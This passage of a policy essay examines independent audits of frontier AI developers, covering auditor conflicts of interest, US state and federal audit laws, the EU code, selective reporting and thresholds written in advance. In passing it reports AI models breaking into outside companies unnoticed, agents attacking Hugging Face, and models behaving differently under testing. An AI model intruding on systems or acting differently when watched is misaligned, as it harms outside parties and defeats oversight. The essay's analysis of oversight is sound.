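Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview of new AI laws, cites Andersen to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, and that accounting firms therefore stake their reputations on every client. But that risk didn't stop the partners in charge of Enron, even though Andersen had some 85,000 employees and stood to lose everything. The partners may have thought discovery unlikely. They also had more to gain from Enron's fees than most of their colleagues, while the loss fell on the whole firm. A large evaluation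 company could have the same problem if one team's careers depended on one developer.

### The PCAOB

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that regulates the auditors of public companies. The SEC appoints the board's five members and can overrule them. Public companies pay for most of the board's budget through a mandatory fee, so accounting firms cannot cut off its funding. Firms must register with the board before auditing public companies, and the board can investigate, fine and bar auditors.

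Each year, the board's inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public-company clients. They visit the others at least every three years. They re-examine some audits, chosen partly for their risk, and read the auditor's working papers to see whether the evidence supported the opinion. The board publishes the failings they find in those audits, but it keeps criticism of a firm's general quality controls secret if the firm fixes the fault within a year.

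These powers raised *d* and *L*. The Act also reduced *F* by stopping auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It did less to change *r*, because the company still chooses its auditor and can replace it, although a committee of independent directors must now make the decision. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Congress left that requirement out of the Act.

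Some evidence suggests that the inspections improved audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not inspect because foreign governments kept its inspectors out. All of them had foreign clients listed in the United States. The auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups of countries may have differed in other ways, but the finding fits the idea that auditors work harder when someone may check their work.

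Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspection regime began. This suggests that investors trusted the accounts more, but it is weaker evidence that the accounts were better.

Inspection has not made audits reliable, however. In 2023, two decades after the reform, the board's staff found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in about 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. The share for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors look for audits that are likely to have problems.

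Inspections also lose much of their value if the auditor knows where the inspectors will look. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million after staff used leaked lists of upcoming PCAOB inspections to revise audits they had already finished. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced. Congress has since considered abolishing the PCAOB, and nobody has yet built an equivalent for auditors of AI developers.

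### Designs for AI auditors

California has enacted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The FRONTIER Act would set up a federal system of licensed *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contract | The developer | The developer | Nobody in particular |
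| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | The developer | The Commerce Department |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, at market rates | California's Government Operations Agency |
| Assignment as in Gujarat | A regulator, at random | A common pool | An independent body that repeats some tests |
| Government examiners | The government | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | Legislators and courts |
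| Unpaid evaluator | The developer, by invitation | Donors | Donors and readers |

The developer chooses the auditor in four of the six. Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors and punish bad ones, but the developer can still look for the most agreeable licensed firm.

### Hadfield's objection and the case for a market

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a system she calls *regulatory markets*. A government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues that efforts to govern AI have mostly focused on what the rules should be, and that law must also build the institutions that write and apply the rules.

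Hadfield wrote *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) with Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, the nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model. They object that developers evaluate their own safety, decide which failures matter and decide what the public should know, and they argue that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system." Their example is Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Nobody had noticed at the time, and no independent body could have discovered the break-ins or forced the company to disclose them.

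The objection is mainly to self-assessment, but it also applies to an evaluator whom the developer picks and can drop. Even if the evaluator is honest, the public can't tell whether the developer chose it for its skill or its leniency, or how many stricter ones the developer turned down.

Freedman and Hadfield want a law that requires independent verification and so creates a market for it. Most experts on frontier AI safety now work for the developers. Steady demand would give engineers, security researchers and auditors a reason to build careers outside those companies. Trusted independent assessments could also allow insurers to cover AI risks, which they now have little basis for pricing.

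Fathom also argues that the technology changes faster than legislators can revise a list of tests, so the law should state the required result and let competing verifiers improve their methods. The government would revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable in practice. Fathom says it accepts no donations from corporations, including frontier developers.

However, competition pushes auditors to give buyers what they want, and a developer may want a pass. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from AI Frontiers, makes this objection to all IVO proposals, including Hadfield's. Gujarat's old system supports the objection. Its certified private auditors competed by charging less than the work cost and by gaining a reputation for leniency. The board could withdraw their certificates, but this threat meant little because nobody routinely repeated their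 measurements.

A market of AI verifiers would therefore depend on how well the government could recognise bad work. Fathom proposes judging verifiers by real-world outcomes, which should work for common failures, such as a safeguard that users break every week, but works poorly for catastrophic risk. A verifier could approve ten unsafe developers and keep a perfect record for years because no disaster happened. Taking away its licence after a disaster would be of little use. Randomly re-examining verifiers' work would give earlier warning.

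The AI Frontiers essay proposes that insurers hire the auditors instead. If developers had to carry liability insurance, insurers would assess the risk with their own money at stake. An insurer that hired a lenient auditor would set its premiums too low and lose money. Freedman and Hadfield expect the reverse order, in which verification comes first and makes insurance possible. Insurance also has the same weakness as heavy fines, because an insurer can't lose more than its capital, and the worst accidents might cost far more.

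The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows how far the FRONTIER Act deals with the conflict of interest. Companies would have to retain an IVO if they had gross revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, as measured over three years. Few companies are that large, so each would be a valuable client. A Commerce Department official would license and oversee the IVOs. The GAO, Congress's audit office, would report every year on the market and on whether IVOs remained independent of the industry. Its reports could reveal that developers kept switching to the most lenient IVO, but the GAO could only recommend a remedy.

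### California and Virginia

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. An IVO must have expert staff, manage conflicts of interest and not be controlled by the company it assesses. Poor record-keeping, weak cybersecurity and misleading reports can count against it. Each year, it must report changes to its methods and sources of funding.

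The payment rule lets an IVO accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but the developer can still hire someone else next year, so both *r* and *F* remain.

SB 813 also does not require developers to hire an IVO, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing for the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. Earlier versions were more ambitious. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a state commission that would have set minimum standards and a more demanding tier above them. According to the AI Frontiers essay, developers who met an accredited body's standards would also have gained protection against lawsuits for harm.

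Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive, which gives developers a modest reason to buy one. It may also make a lenient audit more attractive, since a favourable report could help in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the people their products affect.

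AB 1405 regulates auditors. The agency must open a public registry by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says the public will be able to report misconduct, and that the agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not work for a client if they have an interest in it that would impair their independence.

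Auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way. Earlier drafts would have extended this ban to twelve months after the audit. Without that extension, an auditor can finish a favorable report and start negotiating for a job with the developer a few days later. The prospect of a salary then has the same effect as the prospect of future fees, and the salary goes to the individual who writes the report.

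Together the two laws raise *L*, because an auditor can lose its designation and its place on the registry. They may also raise *d*, since complaints can lead to an investigation, but outsiders will seldom know enough about a confidential audit to complain. Neither the text of SB 813 nor the digest of AB 1405 requires the agency to repeat a sample of the work, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let a state agency license independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only orders a commission of legislators to study the idea. The commission had until 1 November 2026 to report on whether usable measures of AI risk exist, what a framework would cost and, if it favoured one, whether licensing was feasible. The Transparency Coalition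 expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Connecticut has gone further with a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs, according to the AI Frontiers essay. Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

Illinois, by contrast, will require frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Compulsory audits create steady work for auditors, which makes the method of choosing auditors more important.

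### Reviewers whom the government assigns

If a government assigned the reviewer, either a private firm or its own staff, the developer could no longer shop for one. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries and kinds of audit, including aircraft certification, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. It finds that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, where checking is expensive and intrusive, where the information is sensitive, and where a few firms dominate the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, public officials help gather the evidence and judge it themselves.

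Most of these conditions hold for frontier AI. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could examine governance and security, and test models from the outside.

The comparison shows who audits each industry but does not measure which arrangement catches the most problems. Stein and colleagues partly assume that industries have ended up with auditors who suit them. They also estimate that their recommendation might require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

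Assigning private reviewers would need fewer officials. Leicht, a writer on AI policy, wants a few people from a third-party organisation stationed permanently inside each developer, and wants the government to be able to send them in. They would read logs, follow internal discussions and ask to speak to executives. Stein and colleagues expect publicly appointed auditors to compete for reappointment by doing better work, rather than by being lenient as auditors chosen by their clients do.

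But they note that many such auditors have conflicts of interest in practice because they also sell consulting. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, sells many other services. If a government assigned a firm like that to a developer, *F* would include everything else the developer might buy from it, as it did for Andersen at Enron. Random assignment would need a ban on other business between the auditor and the developer.

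### Evaluators who refuse payment

An evaluator can also refuse fees, as METR did for its study at Anthropic. The developer then can't offer more money for a more favorable report, and the evaluator has no fee income to lose.

A donor-funded evaluator still has something to lose, because it needs access to the frontier models it studies. If a developer ends that access after a harsh report, the evaluator loses the material for its next study and perhaps its donors' reason for supporting it. In the condition, *F* then stands for the value of future access, which could be high for an organisation with only a few developers to study. Donors may also have their own interests, such as shares in a developer or strong views about how dangerous AI is.

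Donations can pay for a few deep studies more easily than for yearly audits of every frontier developer. A government could pay for the yearly audits through a compulsory levy and let unpaid evaluators re-examine some of them. Those evaluators would need a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

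## What an audit checks the developer against

An honest auditor with full access still needs a standard to judge the developer by. Most of the new audit rules use the developer's own safety framework as that standard. The auditor can then check *compliance*, which is whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, or *adequacy*, which is whether following the framework perfectly would keep the risk low enough.

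### Compliance and adequacy

In the invented virus case, the developer had promised not to release a model that gives working instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Suppose its framework had instead said it would hold a model back only if more than ten of fifty test answers gave such instructions. The company runs the test properly, gets four, records the result and launches. An auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong, but one checking adequacy would fail the company. If each answer is independent, someone who asks this model nine times has a better than even chance of getting working instructions, and someone who asks thirty times has about a 92 percent chance.

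A company can also break its promises and still release a harmless model. For example, it might promise that two outside laboratories will repeat every test, then use only one.

Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy, because the auditor mostly compares a company's promises with its records. To judge adequacy, the auditor also has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and experts disagree about that. But a company can make a compliance audit easier to pass by promising less. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The companies generally had not put a number on the risk they would accept. Some have revised their frameworks since, but full compliance with the versions scored would have been weak evidence that a company was managing its risks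 adequately.

The main laws and proposals differ in what they ask outsiders to judge:

| Rule | What outsiders judge | How often | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance | Yearly | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance | Yearly | Bill in Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Compliance and adequacy | Yearly for compliance, at least every six months for adequacy | Bill in Congress |
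| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The model's risks | For each new model, with exceptions | In use, but companies choose whether to sign |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Compliance, the model's risks and the developer's own risk report | Yearly for compliance, at least every 120 days for the rest | Passed by the Senate only |
| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | The developer's safety work, from inside the company | Continuing presence | Introduced on 7 December |

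### The Illinois audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require such companies only to describe how they use outside assessors.

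The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed bill that preceded the final law, lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover, including danger thresholds, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. The company must follow its framework, publish a report with each new model and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Every year, an outside auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and explain any material departures. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out.

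None of the ten topics requires a particular level of safety. The framework must define thresholds, but the company chooses them, so the developer with the limit of ten in fifty could pass the audit. The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor one way to question the substance. If that developer had announced that its model could not help anyone grow a virus, the four answers would contradict the announcement.

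In the engrossed bill, the audit covers only the section containing these duties, so it leaves out incident reports and whistleblower protections. Latham & Watkins says the audit in the signed law covers the whole Act.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may insist that the auditor read the materials on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The bill does not mention interviews, which could be a serious gap, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

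Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the engrossed bill gives them no clear right to the full one, so perhaps only the auditor will know if the company redacted too much.

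The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Companies may struggle to find auditors by then. Latham & Watkins notes that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit first. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the first auditors will have to invent much of the method because, Krywko reports, no standard exists for a rigorous audit of frontier AI.

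### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require compliance audits of large developers and add an adequacy assessment for the largest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Congress had not passed it by 10 September (MLex, 2026), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January.

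The lower tier covers developers that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Their annual audit would resemble the Illinois one, but the auditor could also question staff and examine the company's systems. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. If those requirements were demanding enough, a company could not adopt a threshold as lax as ten in fifty, so the government would partly decide whether a framework is adequate before the audit began.

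The largest developers would also have to retain an IVO, the licensed auditor described earlier. The IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its response to detected risks were adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold bad findings.

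The developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was enough. The developer's summary for the government would have to include the IVO's conclusion on compliance and any significant concerns about adequacy. If the IVO decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. The Commerce official could also order a new assessment to see whether the findings could be reproduced. This is close to the repeat measurements that worked in Gujarat, except that the bill leaves the repeat to the official's discretion.

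### Weighing benefits against risk

The IVO's standard would be "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, a model passes if

*B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would do. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes as long as *p* is below 20 percent. A more useful model could pass with an even higher risk.

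The test also does not require every cheap improvement. If a model passes with a 10 percent risk, the developer could leave out a $1 million safeguard that would cut the risk to 1 percent. British workplace safety law would not allow this, because it requires employers to reduce risks until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals limit the risk of death that a reactor poses to people living nearby to a small fraction of their other risks, however much the electricity is worth.

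The comparison also favours the developer because it counts any anticipated benefit, but the only harms it counts are single-incident catastrophes of the kinds listed in the bill. The benefits would go largely to the developer and its customers, while a catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model. US drug regulators weigh benefits against risks too, but the patient who takes a drug's risks generally also gets its benefits, and trials on hundreds or thousands of people show how often side effects occur.

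Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. One competent IVO might put *p* at 1 percent and another at 30 percent, so the same model would pass with the first and fail with the second. Applicants for an IVO licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, subject to federal minimum requirements, and a developer could hire an IVO whose methods tended to give low estimates. An IVO whose estimate proved far too low could lose its licence, but the bill would protect it from lawsuits over the catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

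There is still a case for weighing benefits. A rule that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model, including ones that might help cure diseases, and compliance with a fixed limit on *p* would be just as hard to measure. The bill would also require a named person to sign the assessment, which officials could then dispute. A better standard might combine the comparison with a ceiling on risk and a duty to adopt cheap safeguards. The IVO could also state a range for *p*, so readers could see how much the verdict depended on a guess.

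### Europe, Massachusetts and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since August 2026.

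Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The code makes an exception for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. It makes another for a company that searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company a reason not to search hard.

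The code also distinguishes compliance from adequacy. At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but they can do this themselves. The outside evaluators supply evidence about the model, and the code doesn't require anyone to ask them whether the framework is adequate.

Massachusetts may go further than Illinois. The amendment in *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which Senator Rush offered on 23 July, would require a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. It would also require outsiders to evaluate a developer's models for each kind of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The evaluators would have access to the most capable models, and the company would have to give reasonable answers to their questions. They would examine how far the models could automate AI research.

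The evaluators would also review the developer's latest risk report. They would have to say whether its reasoning was rigorous, whether its redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with any of its claims, including the overall level of risk. They would publish their own report, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the auditor's. The developer could still redact the evaluators' report on specified grounds, but it would be hard to hide that they disagreed.

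The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the package containing its AI rules on 24 July. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) reports that the House version has no such rules and that negotiators from both chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. They had still not agreed on 3 December, and the bill dies if they do not agree by 5 January. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and other big technology firms disagree over the bill's evaluations, which would take place every four months.

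California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is at a much earlier stage. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session. Her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. An evaluator would already be inside the company when staff first wanted to use a risky model.

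Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses AB 1 but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He notes that the bill would lower the size threshold for covered models to 10^25 operations and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. It has two unusually powerful backers, the speaker of the Assembly as a co-author and the state's attorney general as a co-sponsor. But Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) points out that a draft federal law could conflict with some of California's proposals.

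### New York City's hiring law

An audit law can also fail because it covers too few companies. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions. Those employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

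In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that says a recruiter makes the real decision may not need an audit, and outsiders cannot tell it apart from one that ignores the law.

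New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had also missed potential cases of non-compliance. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case, while the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The law's audits are also narrow. The auditor calculates whether a tool selects people of different sexes and races at different rates. The law sets no limit on the difference, and an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites the law as an example of rules that seem too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour.

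The AI laws avoid part of this problem by using numbers to decide who is covered. A company can dispute whether software "substantially" assists a recruiter more easily than it can dispute its revenue. But a laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales would escape both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act's audits, since both apply only above a minimum revenue. AB 1 would cover it by counting research spending instead.

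A law that covers the right companies can still fail if its definitions are vague. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government. A framework leaves the company even more discretion, because the developer sets much of the standard that a compliance audit checks it against. New York gave employers a similar kind of discretion when it let them decide whether they needed an audit.

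### What tests and records can show

Judging adequacy depends heavily on tests, and tests lag behind models. Suppose experts spend a year writing virology questions that current models often get wrong, and the next model answers nearly all of them correctly. The model after that cannot score much higher, so the test cannot show whether it is slightly or far more dangerous. The experts must write harder questions, or run slow and expensive trials to see whether beginners do better in a real laboratory with the model's help. By the time they finish, the developer may have released another model.

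Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them, so good results do not guarantee good behaviour in ordinary use.

Auditors' expertise also limits what they can check. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands. Few evaluators could assemble such a team for even one frontier developer.

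But an audit of a company's practices and records can also produce findings that hold however the model behaves in tests. In the virus case, the auditor could check whether the company ran its fifty questions before or after the launch, and whether the tested model was the one customers received. Emails might show that a manager raised the limit from zero to ten after seeing the four bad answers. Access logs could show whether staff had used the model for weeks without the promised monitoring.

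A medical scandal shows what can happen when auditors check neither products nor records. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had approved PIP's quality system. The firm visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. According to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a patient's lawsuit, it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

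Invoices could have exposed the wrong silicone because regulators had already approved a specific type. If an AI developer has faithfully followed a weak framework, its records will be in order, but the auditor will still need better tests to find out how dangerous the model is.

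## Public reports and failure thresholds set in advance

A developer can mislead readers without publishing a false number if it decides after the tests which results to count. In the invented virus case, the model gave four dangerous answers in fifty. The company could split the fifty answers into five batches of ten. The four dangerous answers could fall in at most four batches, so the company could truthfully report at least one batch of ten with no dangerous answers. Readers could catch this only if the company had announced beforehand that it would ask fifty questions, report every answer and treat one dangerous answer as a failure.

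### What the drug regulator saw

Drug companies have the same opportunity when they publish trials. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance how it will run each trial and which measurement, called the primary outcome, will decide whether the drug worked. The FDA sees the results of all these trials, but doctors mostly see the ones published in medical journals.

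*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's data on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA had data from 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and judged that 38 of the trials had succeeded. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that made them look successful, and three were reported as failures. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51 percent. The drugs' average benefit also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

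The 11 articles are the closest parallel to a developer's safety report, because their authors published but departed from the methods they had given the FDA. Suppose researchers measure ten independent outcomes, and a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of looking effective on each. The drug then has about a 40 percent chance of looking effective on at least one, and if it does, the researchers can write their article about that outcome. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the missing evidence the companies had held back and how much the journals had rejected.

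### Trial registration

In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its researchers had publicly registered it before enrolling patients. Congress made registration compulsory for many trials in 2007 and required researchers to post results, usually within a year of finishing. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, keeps every version of an entry, so anyone can see whether and when researchers changed the primary outcome.

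*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, about when trial registration began, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 afterwards. Having to name an outcome in advance probably made it harder for researchers to report one that looked good by chance, though heart treatment had also improved by then, which left new drugs less room to help.

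Registration works less well when nobody compares the registry entry with the published article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found that 58 had left out promised outcomes or added new ones without saying so. They wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Researchers have also often failed to post trial results as the law requires. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that researchers had posted results for 64 percent of 4,209 trials and had met the deadline for 41 percent. The FDA could fine violators more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

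Reporting has improved, though. When Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, they found that journals had accurately reported nearly half of the unsuccessful trials, up from about a tenth in the original comparison.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company defines its danger thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable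 and made in good faith.

As in Illinois, a company may withhold material on grounds such as trade secrets and public safety, but must describe what it removed. It must also keep the full version for five years. Companies send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state's emergency services office, usually every three months, and the public has no right to see them.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar publication duties from 1 January 2027, overseen by an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped the ban when they brought the law closer to California's, so neither state sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

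Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high", and the framework linked that rating to safeguards against a model that acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

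OpenAI may well have meant this from the start, but outsiders could not check. If the framework had named a test for long-range independence and set a passing score, The Midas Project could have compared the published result with that score.

### How much developers disclose

Developers seem to be disclosing less than they did in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they publish information about training data, risks and use. The average score was 41, down from 58 in the previous edition. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The 2025 index used revised indicators and a different list of companies, so part of the drop may come from those changes.

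The index counts what companies disclose, so a company could score well even if it chose its tests after seeing the results. A detailed report can also reveal problems that an index would miss. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that for 11 months it had run contractors' conversations with its models without the filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

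Mowshowitz (2026) had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he welcomes them because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. His approval depends on the company not having silently left out the worst. Anthropic's policy may have encouraged the disclosure about the filters, since it requires each report to discuss important cases where safeguards departed from the previous report's description. Like a trial registry, the earlier report gives readers something to compare the new one with.

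### How a threshold is written

A *threshold* is a test result or observation, fixed in advance, that obliges a developer to act. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research is a good example, because the company has published both the text and a history of its changes. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company can reach this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

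1. Anthropic observes or expects that AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate. The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
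3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which together equal a ninefold increase in scale. A company progressing at twice the normal rate would therefore achieve an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. In general, if normal progress multiplies scale by *G* a year, a company moving *s* times as fast multiplies it by *G* to the power *s*. If *G* is 9 and *s* is 1.97, scale increases about 76-fold in a year.

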